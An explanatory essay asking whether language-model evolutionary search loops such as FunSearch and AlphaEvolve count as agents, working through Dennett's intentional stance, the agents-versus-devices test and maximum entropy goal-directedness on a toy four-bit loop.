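# Is a Language-Model Evolutionary Search Loop an Agent? Formal Tests of Goal-Directedness Applied to Program Search

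## What is a language-model evolutionary search loop, and what is being asked about it?

A language-model evolutionary search loop is a system that finds programs by repeated trial. A language model writes a new program, fixed code runs it and scores it, and a fixed procedure decides which programs go into the model's next prompt. The cycle repeats a few hundred times in some runs and about a million in others. Google DeepMind built the two best-known examples, FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025), and both have produced mathematical constructions better than any previously known.

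The method needs problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to grade. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve as particularly suited to constructing complicated mathematical objects with good quantitative properties, such as satisfying an inequality with a good numerical constant.

The search loop is the whole repeating process. The proposer is the language model inside it, and the scorer is the code that runs a program and returns a number. The selection rule determines which programs stay and which ones the proposer receives later. Specialists also use terms from biology, which *EvoMaestro* (2026) sets out. The stored programs form a population, the ones chosen for modification are parents, and many systems split the population into islands that evolve separately.

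The loop looks purposeful from outside, because its scores climb and after enough cycles it produces a program nobody had thought of. But it consists of a model that completes text, a scoring function that may be only a few lines long, and some bookkeeping code, and it isn't obvious that any of these has a goal. The question is whether there is an agent here and, if so, which part of the loop it is.

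### One cycle of FunSearch

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applies FunSearch to several problems, including the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 or 2 in which no three vectors lie on a line, and the problem is to find the largest one. The user supplies the scorer, an initial program, which can be trivial, and usually a skeleton, which is code that stays fixed while FunSearch changes the rest. For cap sets, the skeleton adds vectors one at a time, highest priority first, and skips any that would put three on a line. FunSearch rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities, and the score is the size of the resulting set.

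A cycle starts in the program database. The selection rule picks an island at random and then draws two programs from it, with a preference for high scores and short code. To do this it groups programs with identical scores on every test input into clusters, and it picks cluster *i*, with score *s*ᵢ, with probability

P(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T).

*T* is a "temperature". Lowering it shifts probability toward the top-scoring clusters, until they get nearly all of it. FunSearch lowers *T* as an island fills up and periodically resets it, so the choice of parents gets greedier and then becomes less greedy after each reset.

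The prompt lists the two programs in order of score, with the weaker named "priority_v0" and the stronger "priority_v1". The header of an empty function called "priority_v2" follows, and the model fills in the body. The prompt contains little else. According to Romera-Paredes and colleagues, it includes no numerical scores, so only the order and version numbers indicate the ranking. A user can add comments about the problem to the code, but they believe that the model makes little use of context and works best as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional good idea.

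Separate machines then run the new program and discard it if it crashes, exceeds its time or memory limit, or returns an invalid output. Otherwise, the program enters the database on the same island as its parents, even if it doesn't outscore them. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island.

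"Keep the best" describes the loop only loosely, because a mediocre program can stay in the database for hours. The selection rule works mainly by making it unlikely that the proposer will ever receive that program. The search takes many cycles. The published results used on the order of a million samples, and only four of 140 runs found the record cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

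AlphaEvolve uses the same basic loop but puts far more in the prompt. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) write the loop as six lines of pseudocode: sample a parent program and some "inspirations" from the database, build a prompt, get an edit from the model, apply the edit to the parent, run the scorer on the child, and store the child with its results. The edit is usually a set of search-and-replace blocks, so the system can change files of several hundred lines without rewriting them.

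Their sample prompt, for a program that trains an image classifier, begins with an instruction to act as an expert software developer and improve the code iteratively. Next come an earlier program with its scores (average 0.513), the current program with its scores (average 0.624), and a request for a new idea. Users can add equations, instructions or whole papers. The model can also write instructions for its own later prompts, and these evolve as the programs do, but in a separate database.

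| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier programs in the prompt | Two, from one island | A parent and several others |
| Trace of the score | Order and version number | Printed numbers |
| Task description | Optional comments in the code | Written instructions, plus any context the user adds |
| Other feedback | None described | Program outputs; instructions from the second database |

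This difference matters when judging the proposer. AlphaEvolve's proposer receives a written description of the task and a numerical score, so its output could in principle depend on both, while FunSearch's proposer receives mostly two ranked pieces of code.

The user writes the scorer, a function that can return one or more numbers. The user can also have a separate language model grade a quality such as simplicity and add that grade to the scores. To decide which programs to keep, AlphaEvolve combines islands with a scheme inspired by MAP-Elites, an algorithm that sorts programs into cells by some feature, such as length, and keeps the best in each cell. Accounts differ on which new programs are stored. The pseudocode stores every child that the scorer has run, whereas Gorantala, Tong and colleagues (2026) write in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs*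 that only top-ranked correct programs are stored.

Google has sold AlphaEvolve as a cloud service to all customers since July 2026. The cycle is much the same as in 2025, with a newer proposer. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists Gemini 4 Argon as the default model for experiments created since October 26, 2026. The scorer can now return short written comments with its numbers. According to Google Cloud's *Context and prompt configuration*, the service adds these comments to later prompts and varies its instructions to the model from one generation to the next so that the model doesn't keep making similar proposals.

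The proposer retains very little of this. FunSearch uses a frozen model, whose weights stay fixed throughout the search. Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) note in *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* that AlphaEvolve-style search in general does not train the model on the target problem. Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AgenticEvolve* that these systems by default produce each candidate with a single request to the model, so no conversation carries over between candidates. Their own system instead assigns each island a model that keeps a running conversation and runs its own experiments. In the standard design, then, the loop's memory is the database. If the proposer reliably writes better programs on its thousandth call than on its first, the reason must be the prompt, because nothing else about the proposer has changed.

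### Five places to look for the agent

The word "agent" could attach to at least five things.

| Candidate | What it includes | What it carries from cycle to cycle |
|---|---|---|
| One proposer call | One prompt and the program that comes back | Nothing |
| The proposer across calls | The same model answering every prompt in a run | Its fixed weights |
| The selection rule | The code that stores, samples and deletes programs | The database |
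| The search loop | Proposer, scorer and selection rule together | The database |
| The loop with its designers | The search loop plus the people who set it up and read its results | The database, and whatever those people remember and intend |

The scorer on its own is not on the list. It chooses nothing.

The distinction between a single call and the proposer across calls determines what counts as behavior. A single call is only one choice in one situation. To check whether the model's output changes sensibly with the programs it is given, an observer needs a whole run, which contains thousands of choices in different situations.

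If the boundary also includes the designers, the question becomes almost too easy, because the system then contains people who have goals. This boundary still belongs on the list, since some of the purpose that an observer attributes to the loop may be the designers' own. In Novikov and colleagues' diagram of the division of labor, the human defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out "How?". In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the mathematician designs a scorer that reflects the intended mathematics, interprets the resulting constructions, and supplies the arguments that turn them into theorems. In the encryption work of Gorantala and colleagues, people wrote the prompts, the starting program and the scorer, and a programmer reviews the winning code before merging it.

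People also intervene partway through. One FunSearch run raised a lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with dimension to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program, noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically within four groups of three, and restricted the next search to objects with that kind of symmetry. That search raised the bound to 2.2202. A description of the search that omits the researchers' step would wrongly attribute the idea of using this symmetry to the loop alone.

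Whether there is any fact about which of these boundaries is the right one is itself in dispute.

### Why the product name doesn't help

Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), presents the system as a "New AI agent". Novikov and colleagues also call it a coding agent, and in a table caption they call FunSearch "our previous agent". Romera-Paredes and colleagues had introduced FunSearch seventeen months earlier as "an evolutionary procedure".

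Other descriptions vary just as widely. Bhan and colleagues call AlphaEvolve an evolutionary algorithm, while Gorantala and colleagues call it an agentic framework. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, market it as an agent. The API reference for the same product contains both "the AlphaEvolve agent" and "a monotonic hill-climbing algorithm" as descriptions. Hill climbing is one of the simplest search methods, in which the algorithm tries a nearby option and moves there if it's better.

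Google's documentation is inconsistent about which parts of the system belong to the agent. In a tutorial for new users, Google uses "AlphaEvolve agent" for the part on its own servers that generates candidates, and "evolution loop" for the script on the user's machine that fetches and scores them, which puts the scorer outside the agent. Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent* includes the scorer in the "agent harness", even though the customer has to write it. Google based these boundaries on how the product is packaged, not on tests of how any part behaves.

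### What goal-directedness means

Behavior is goal-directed to the degree that a tendency to bring about a certain outcome explains it. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise in terms of prediction. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at either the left or the right end. If the mouse always goes toward the cheese, we can predict its moves correctly by assuming that it is trying to get cheese, whereas we would be wrong half the time if we assumed that it moves at random. If the mouse always goes left, it still gets the cheese on half of its trips, but assuming that it is trying to get cheese doesn't help us predict its moves.

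Goal-directedness comes in degrees and is always directedness toward a particular outcome, so the question of whether the search loop's proposer is goal-directed is incomplete until someone names the goal. The loop's success is weak evidence of goal-directedness, because if the loop never discards its best program, its best score can't fall, whatever the proposer does. MacDermott and colleagues treat goal-directedness as a key aspect of agency but not the whole of it, so a system could score well on their measure and still fail another test of agency.

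Whether the loop is an agent matters because some safety proposals depend on the answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues for non-agentic AI that is "safe by design". Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* makes the milder claim that AI is probably manageable if it remains a controllable tool. If a loop can be an agent even when the language model proposing its programs is not, then showing that the model has no goals does not show that the system built around it has none.

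### A loop with sixteen programs

A toy version of the loop is small enough to work through by hand. A "program" is a string of four bits, so there are sixteen possible programs. A program's score is the number of ones it contains, so the best program is 1111. The search starts from the parent 0011, which scores 2. Each proposal flips one bit of the parent to make a child, and the selection rule keeps whichever of the two scores higher. Flipping one bit always changes the score by one, so the parent and child never tie.

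Three proposers differ only in how they choose the bit. The blind proposer flips one of the four at random. The informed proposer makes an improving flip (a zero into a one) 80% of the time and a worsening flip the other 20%, and it chooses evenly among the flips of each kind. The perfect proposer always makes an improving flip, again choosing evenly. From 0011 the possibilities are these:

| Child | Score | Program kept | Blind | Informed | Perfect |
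|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1011 | 3 | 1011 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 0111 | 3 | 0111 | 25% | 40% | 50% |
| 0001 | 1 | 0011 | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| 0010 | 1 | 0011 | 25% | 10% | 0% |

At 1111 no flip improves anything, and at 0000 every flip does. In both places all three proposers simply pick a bit at random.

The blind proposer represents the random mutations of older evolutionary programming, and the perfect proposer sets an upper limit. The 80% is a convenient number, not an estimate. On a hard problem, a real proposer improves on the parent program far less often; otherwise FunSearch would not have needed a million samples.

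Real loops can be nearly as simple as the toy. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) reports ten new packing records, found for $28 by a single Python script that calls a model once per iteration and keeps only the best program so far. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are more complicated, because they keep many programs at once and sometimes build on a weaker one.

The definitions specify how often the informed proposer improves on its parent, but not why. It might flip zeros because its prompt includes the rule that ones score points, or because training gave it a tendency to produce ones, which would persist even if the scorer started counting zeros. Starting from 0011 under the present scorer, we couldn't tell these two explanations apart.

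## Is the loop easier to predict as an agent or as a device?

The idea of testing for a goal by prediction comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) described three ways to predict the next move of a chess-playing computer. From the physical stance, the observer works out the move from the state of the circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer works through the program's instructions and assumes that the hardware works. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows where the pieces are, and predicts that it will make the best available move.

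The physical stance would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, which left an opponent with the intentional stance. The intentional stance seldom picks out a single move, but Dennett (1981) notes in *True Believers* that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position are worth considering, so the stance narrows the options a great deal.

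The intentional stance is easy to abuse. Dennett gives the example of attributing to a lectern the belief that it is at the center of the civilized world and the desire to stay there above all else. This always correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett points out that we already knew it would and chose the beliefs and desires to fit, so the stance added no predictive power. In his view, anyone may adopt the stance toward anything, but how well it works is an objective fact.

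Which stance is useful also depends on the observer's role. Dennett assigns the intentional stance to the computer's opponent, the design stance to whoever redesigns it, and the physical stance to the repairman. For a search loop, the similar roles are a mathematician who wonders how AlphaEvolve will respond to a new scorer, a developer who changes how it samples parents, and a technician who repairs a failed server.

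### From stances to probabilities

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned two of the stances into a calculation and set the design stance aside in a footnote. They call a system a device when the observer describes it by its input-output mapping, and an agent when the observer describes it by the function it optimizes.

Orseau and colleagues use three of Dennett's examples to compare describing a system as an agent with describing it as a device. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, but Newton's laws do. The agent description works better for a program that plays the board game go at a high level. Their example is DeepMind's AlphaGo policy network, which plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights, whereas "it wants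 to win at go" is very short. For a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple.

The calculation starts with a list of possible device descriptions. Each one assigns a probability to the outputs that the observer actually saw, given the inputs, and the weighted average of these probabilities is the device likelihood, *M*_d. The observer then lists possible goals and works out the best actions for each. The assumed agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Averaging over every error rate ε from 0 to 1, and then over the goals, gives the agent likelihood, *M*_g. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

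P(agent | behavior) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d).

Fixing a short list of goals in advance stops the test from counting the lectern as an agent. Without any restriction on goals, the test would be useless, since *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that every deterministic behavior is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment.

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. The device descriptions could use only the kind of cell in front of the triangle and its last move, which makes 24 contexts. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one per balloon. The researchers moved the triangle along chosen paths and computed how well each set of descriptions predicted them. The loss below is the negative natural logarithm of the likelihood, so lower is better.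 A difference of 1 means that one set gave the path about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

| Path | Device loss | Agent loss | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps (shortest route: 36) | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
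| Toward the magenta balloon, then to the green one | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

A clumsy path can still count as an agent's, as the path to the blue balloon shows. The test is more sensitive to what the observer puts on the lists. The path that switches balloons counts as an agent's only because the researchers allowed the goal to change partway. With a single fixed goal, the agent loss rises to 92.1, and the path counts as a device's instead. The wall-follower could not count as an agent that wants to avoid walls, because that goal was not on the list.

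The random path exposes a different weakness. Giving each of the four moves a probability of 1/4 would have produced a loss of 138.6, lower than that of either the agent or the device description. The test has no "neither" option, so it classifies the path by whichever description has the lower loss, even when both predict it poorly.

### The selection rule as a thermostat

Xu and Rivera note in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) that Orseau and colleagues tested their method only in small gridworlds. The sixteen-program loop is small enough that the same calculation can be done by hand.

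Suppose an observer watches its selection rule make ten choices between a parent and a child. The child scores higher in five and the parent in the other five, and the rule keeps the higher scorer all ten times. (The ten must come from several runs, because a four-bit program can gain a one at most four times.)

On the agent side, the observer allows two goals, more ones and fewer ones. Take more ones first. The observer doesn't know how reliably the rule pursues this goal, so the first correct choice gets a probability of 1/2. After one success the next gets 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 10/11. Nearly everything cancels in the product:

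1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11 = 1/11.

Oddly, the goal of fewer ones also gives 1/11, because the error rate can be as high as 100%. A system with that goal that errs ten times in a row behaves exactly like one that has the goal of more ones and makes no errors. The average of the two is therefore 1/11. Capping the error rate at 50% removes the oddity and leaves the average unchanged, but the goal of more ones then contributes all but 1/2,048 of it.

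On the device side, the observer treats "child higher" and "parent higher" as separate contexts and learns separately what the rule does in each. Five successes in a row get 1/2 × 2/3 × … × 5/6 = 1/6, and the two contexts together get 1/36. The probability that the rule is an agent is therefore

(1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) = 36/47, or about 77%.

The device description had the lower likelihood because it had to learn the same rule separately in two contexts. If the observer allows it to use the rule "take the higher number", there is one context with ten successes, the device likelihood is also 1/11, and the probability of "agent" falls to 50%. A more limited vocabulary raises the probability of "agent". Suppose the device description can't refer to scores and must learn a separate response to each pair of programs. If all ten pairs are different, each choice is the first for its pair, so the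 device description gives it probability 1/2.

| What the device description can refer to | Device likelihood | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| The exact pair of programs | 1/1,024 | 99% |
| Whether the child or the parent scores higher | 1/36 | 77% |
| "The higher number" | 1/11 | 50% |

More evidence doesn't help. After a hundred choices split evenly between the two cases, the middle row rises to 96% and the bottom row stays at 50%.

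I would trust the bottom row, since comparing two numbers is about as basic an operation as a machine can perform.

The rule is then like the thermostat, because "if the child's number is higher, keep the child" and "get the score as high as possible" are equally short and predict the same choices. A goal gives a shorter description when the best action depends on something beyond the immediate input. The triangle heading for the magenta balloon turns left at one empty cell and right at another, and the balloon's position explains both turns. Here the best choice depends only on the numbers the rule receives, because the scorer has already reduced each program to a number.

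Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* gives a reason not to attribute goals in such cases. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different inputs. Its goal shows what those behaviors have in common, which a purely physiological account is unlikely to do. By that standard, we don't need to attribute a goal to the selection rule, because a single comparison is already common to everything it does.

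Orseau and colleagues recognize that the choice of vocabulary affects the result. In the most general version of their test, the device descriptions are all possible computer programs, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Some of those programs compute the best action for a goal and take it. Describing an agent as a device therefore never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits, however long the observer watches. To weaken this effect, they suggest also penalizing programs that take long to run. This penalty can make everything look like an agent, so they propose a compensating penalty on goals. The observer has to choose the size of both penalties.

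Real selection rules are harder to describe as goal-seekers than the toy one. According to Gorantala and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's ranking balances the score against diversity in features such as program length and code complexity, so an observer who expects it always to favor the higher scorer will often be wrong. It fits better to say that the loop seeks a high score eventually and keeps variety as a means to it, but unlike the code, that description doesn't predict which weaker program survives.

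### The proposer and its weights

The proposer looks more like AlphaGo's network. A human can't use its weights to predict what it will do, but can use the short description "it is trying to improve the program." In AlphaEvolve, the written task description states the goal. The model may also write out its reasoning before the edit, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes. Dennett observed that language lets us attribute far more specific desires than behavior alone would justify. If the model writes that a fixed step size should be replaced with a variable one, an observer can predict the edit quite well.

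A list of weights is a poor choice for the device description, because nobody predicts a language model that way. A better choice is "it continues a document the way such documents usually continue." This is a design-stance description, the kind that Orseau and colleagues left out, and it is also short. Given the two ranked functions in FunSearch's prompt, both this description and "it is trying to improve the program" predict a plausible third function.

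The two descriptions predict different proposals when the usual continuation is a bad one, for example when a textbook technique scores poorly on the problem. A proposer that kept offering the technique despite seeing its low scores would be easier to predict as something that continues documents. Google's cloud service varies its instructions to stop the model from making similar proposals. This is only weak evidence that the model proposes out of habit, because a proposer with no memory of its earlier calls might repeat itself even if it were trying to improve the program.

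The formal test doesn't settle the question, as the toy example shows. Suppose a proposer makes ten proposals from the parent 0011. The agent description has the same two goals as before, and the device description has a separate estimate of how often the proposer flips each of the four bits. If the informed proposer makes eight improving flips and two worsening ones, spread evenly over the bits, its probability of being an agent is 78%. If the blind proposer makes five of each, spread as evenly as possible, its probability is 72%, although it has no goal. This is so high because an "agent" with a 50% error rate chooses at random here, so the agent description fits the blind proposer with only one number to estimate, while the device description needs three.

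It helps to add a third description, "it picks at random", which gives any ten flips a probability of 1/4¹⁰, or about one in a million. This is 2.7 times the agent likelihood for the blind proposer and about half the agent likelihood for the informed one. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) includes the comparison with chance in the measure.

It is also unclear what the attributed desire belongs to. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) applies Dennett's approach to language models and finds them harder to interpret than people or animals in some cases, because their apparent beliefs change easily with context and they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. AlphaEvolve's sample prompt includes an instruction to act as an expert software developer. The description "it is trying to improve the program" may predict every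 response to that prompt but be of little help in predicting how the same model responds to a different one.

Dennett expects the intentional stance to work even on alien creatures, because natural selection would make them respond appropriately to their surroundings, and we could then predict them by asking what would serve their needs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* describes AlphaEvolve as a loop that mimics natural selection, but the loop selects programs and does not change the proposer's weights. Dennett's argument therefore supports predicting that a late program will suit the scorer. A similar argument about the proposer would have to rest on its training before the search began.

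A version of the test can be run on a real model. Xu and Rivera define goal-directedness as how likely a behavior is if it comes from optimizing a randomly chosen reward, divided by how likely it is under a less goal-directed way of generating behavior. For a rough analogue in language models, they fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 on math problems, training some on every token and others on only one or ten tokens per sequence. They then trained a classifier to tell the copies apart by their internal activity, and it still ranked them correctly on a second set of math problems. This shows that the kind of training leaves a detectable trace, but it doesn't show that a model pursues a goal.

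### The loop as a whole

Users have the most reason to take the intentional stance toward the whole loop. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that subject experts spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and finding the rewards that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Had they treated the loop as an agent that wants a high score, they would have expected it to ignore any requirement missing from the scorer.

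The description "it tries many variants and keeps the high scorers" leads to the same warning, but it predicts more. It accounts for FunSearch's million samples and for the 136 of 140 runs that missed the record cap set. An observer who started by assuming that the loop was rationally seeking large cap sets would have had to keep lowering their estimate of its rationality to account for those runs.

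*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that, on Dennett's criterion, there is at least good evidence that a system really is an intentional agent if ascribing agency to it is useful, and perhaps indispensable. Ascribing agency to the loop is useful but dispensable, since a one-line description of its design predicts its behavior somewhat better.

### Tiny choices and lucky rocks

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) treats the 2018 test as a test of compression. A description that gives a behavior probability *p* lets an observer record that behavior in −log₂ *p* bits, so a higher probability means a shorter record. Ten two-way choices take 10 bits to record without a description and about 3.5 bits with the goal "more ones".

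Their first objection is that when a system has only a few possible behaviors, every policy already has such a short description that stating a goal can't shorten it. This applies to the toy selection rule. With two cases and two choices, there are only four deterministic rules, so specifying one takes 2 bits. The 77% verdict comes from an advantage of 1.7 bits, which disappears once the device description can refer to the higher number. The objection doesn't affect a real proposer, which has an astronomical number of possible outputs.

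The other objection is that a system can behave optimally by accident. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for reducing the flow of water, so a test that considers only what a system actually does may classify the rock as an agent. This objection is weaker for the selection rule, because the observer saw it keep the parent five times and the child five times. A rule that always kept the child would have failed half of those cases. The observer still can't tell from the ten choices whether the rule compares the scorer's numbers or counts the 1s itself, but anyone can find out by reading the code.

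The proposer's case is harder to settle. The informed proposer gets the same 78% whether it flips zeros out of habit or because of its prompt, and more proposals under the same scorer wouldn't show which. Kenton and colleagues would instead change what the system's actions lead to and see whether its behavior adapts. The rock's behavior would not adapt if someone widened the pipe.

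## How goal-directed is each part when measured by degree?

The agent-or-device test gave the blind proposer a 72% chance of being an agent. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) scores a system higher the more a goal helps to predict what it does, and a system that picks at random scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues devised the measure, building on Dennett's intentional stance.

### From a goal to a prediction

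To calculate MEG, an observer picks a decision the system makes, lists the options, and specifies a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For the toy proposer, the options are the four bits it can flip, and the utility is the child's score.

The observer then needs to know what behavior the goal predicts. A system can pursue a goal and often fail, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every possible level of success. From the parent 0011, a child scores either 3 or 1, so a proposer's average can be anything from 1 to 3. Many policies (rules for how often to take each option) give an average of, say, 2.6. One policy flips each zero 40% of the time and each one 10%. Another flips the first bit 80% of the time and the last bit 20%. Of all the policies with that average, the observer uses the first because it has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads its probability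 most evenly, and any further pattern would be an assumption that the goal doesn't justify.

For a single choice, the highest-entropy policy always has the same form:

π_β(d) = exp(β·U(d)) / Σ exp(β·U(d′)).

*U*(*d*) is the expected utility of option *d*, and the sum runs over all the options. The number β sets how strongly the policy favors options with higher expected utility. At β = 0 all options are equally likely, and as β grows nearly all the probability goes to the best ones.

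MEG is the accuracy of the best of these predictions, minus the accuracy of guessing evenly among the *N* options:

MEG = max over β of E[ln π_β(d) − ln(1/N)].

E is the average over what the system actually does. The logarithms are natural, so scores are in nats, each about 1.44 bits. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always goes toward it scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a system makes several choices, their terms are added. If early choices affect later ones, *U*(*d*) must also include the value of what the choice makes possible later. An algorithm computes this value by working backward from the final choice.

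For a single choice in a single situation, substituting the first formula into the second gives a handier version:

MEG = max over β of [β × (the system's average utility) − ln(the average of exp(β·U) over all N options)].

The measure therefore depends only on how well the system does on average and how good the available options are. The best β is the one at which the predicted average utility equals the actual average.

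MEG can't be negative, because β = 0 always does as well as chance. For a single choice it can't exceed ln *N*, and it reaches that only if the system always takes a uniquely best or uniquely worst option. The worst option counts because MEG doesn't distinguish consistently pursuing a goal from consistently working against it, so a proposer that always made a worsening flip from 0011 would score as high as the perfect one. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistently terrible results are no more likely to be accidental than consistently good ones, though they note that a minus sign could mark systems that do worse than chance.

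Rescaling the utility or adding a constant to it does not change MEG, since β adjusts to compensate. In the toy loop, MEG is therefore the same whether the proposer's goal is a high-scoring child or a high score for whichever program the selection rule keeps. From 0011, a good flip produces a child that scores 3, which the rule keeps. A bad flip produces a child that scores 1, so the rule keeps the parent, which scores 2. In both cases the kept program's score is half the child's score plus 1.5.

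MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has a MEG of zero toward any goal it can't affect. When the parent is 1111, every child scores 3, so the selection rule always keeps the parent. Even the perfect proposer then has a MEG of zero toward the score of the kept program.

### One step from 0011

The same calculation works for the proposer, the selection rule and the whole step. The proposer chooses among four flips, and the selection rule chooses between a parent and a child. The whole step has five possible outcomes, because the loop either stays at 0011 or moves to one of the four children.

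| Part | Options | Blind proposer | Informed proposer | Perfect proposer | Upper bound (ln N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 4 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Selection rule | 2 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Whole step | 5 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.92 | 1.61 |

Take the whole step with the blind proposer. The loop moves to one of the two better children half the time and otherwise stays at 0011, so its average gain in score is 0.5. Writing *x* for exp(β), the highest-entropy policy gives the two better children a weight of *x* each, staying a weight of 1, and the two worse children a weight of 1/*x* each. Its average gain is

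(2x − 2/x) / (2x + 1 + 2/x),

which equals 0.5 when *x* = 2. The predicted probabilities are then 1/3 for each better child, 1/6 for staying and 1/12 for each worse child. The average log probability of what the loop actually does is

½ ln(1/3) + ½ ln(1/6) = −1.445.

Guessing evenly among five outcomes gives ln(1/5) = −1.609, and the difference is 0.164 nats. With the informed proposer, the average gain is 0.8, *x* is about 4.16, and the difference is 0.467 nats. With the perfect proposer, β is infinite and the difference is ln(1/2) − ln(1/5) = 0.916 nats.

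The loop scores above zero even with a proposer that scores zero, because the selection rule always rejects worse programs, as we would predict from the goal "more ones". A better proposer raises the loop's score a good deal.

Comparisons within the bottom row are fair because all three loops have the same five possible outcomes. Comparing different rows is misleading because MEG measures the evidence for a goal over chance, and a choice with more options allows more evidence. The selection rule's 0.69 is the maximum for a choice between two options, while the perfect proposer's 0.69 is half its upper bound. The selection rule's score therefore does not show that it is more goal-directed than the loop with an informed proposer, which scores 0.47.

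The score also depends on how finely the observer divides the options. If the observer lists only "better", "same" and "worse" as outcomes of the whole step, the loop with the perfect proposer scores ln 3, or 1.10, instead of 0.92, although it behaves identically. Dividing by the upper bound doesn't solve the problem, because the perfect proposer would get only 50%, since two flips are equally good and it has no reason to prefer one.

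### Hard goals count for more

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. A simulated agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. It gets 10 points in the goal square, loses 10 on a cliff square and loses 1 anywhere else. On 30% of moves, wind carries it one square farther up than intended.

One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to as many as four, and measured the best policy for each version. Another mixed random moves into the policy. Each time, MEG was calculated for the actual points and for an unknown goal. For the unknown goal, a small neural network was used to find the utility function over the squares that best predicted the behavior.

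| Policy | MEG for the actual points | MEG for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Best policy, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Best policy, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Best policy, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random moves | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random moves | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random moves | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% random moves | 0.003 | 0.10 |

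The values are large because they add up over many moves. MEG for the actual points mostly falls as the goal gets bigger, because doing well is weaker evidence of trying when more policies do well. It rises slightly at the end. MEG for the best goal found stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its route better. In the first row, the search found a goal slightly worse than the real one. The search can miss the best goal, so it gives only a lower bound.

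Making just 10% of moves random lowers the score from 37.8 to 2.4. This is probably because the highest-entropy policy makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, while a random move is just as likely next to the cliff as anywhere else. A proposer that usually improves the program but occasionally writes one that crashes could lose most of its score in the same way.

The toy loop also gives more credit for success at something difficult. The informed proposer improves on its parent 80% of the time from each of these parents:

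| Parent | Improving flips | Chance of improving at random | Informed | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.007 | 0.29 |
| 0011 | 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| 0111 | 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.67 | 1.39 |

From 0001 the informed proposer barely beats chance. From 0111 its score is almost a hundred times higher, with the same success rate.

In *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 15 language models as proposers on eight tasks and recorded each model's "local refinement rate", the share of valid proposals that scored higher than the parents in the prompt. This rate is the closest real counterpart to the informed proposer's 80%, and it predicted the final result better than the model's ability to solve the task without a search. But it can't be converted into MEG unless we also know how often a random change would have improved the same parents.

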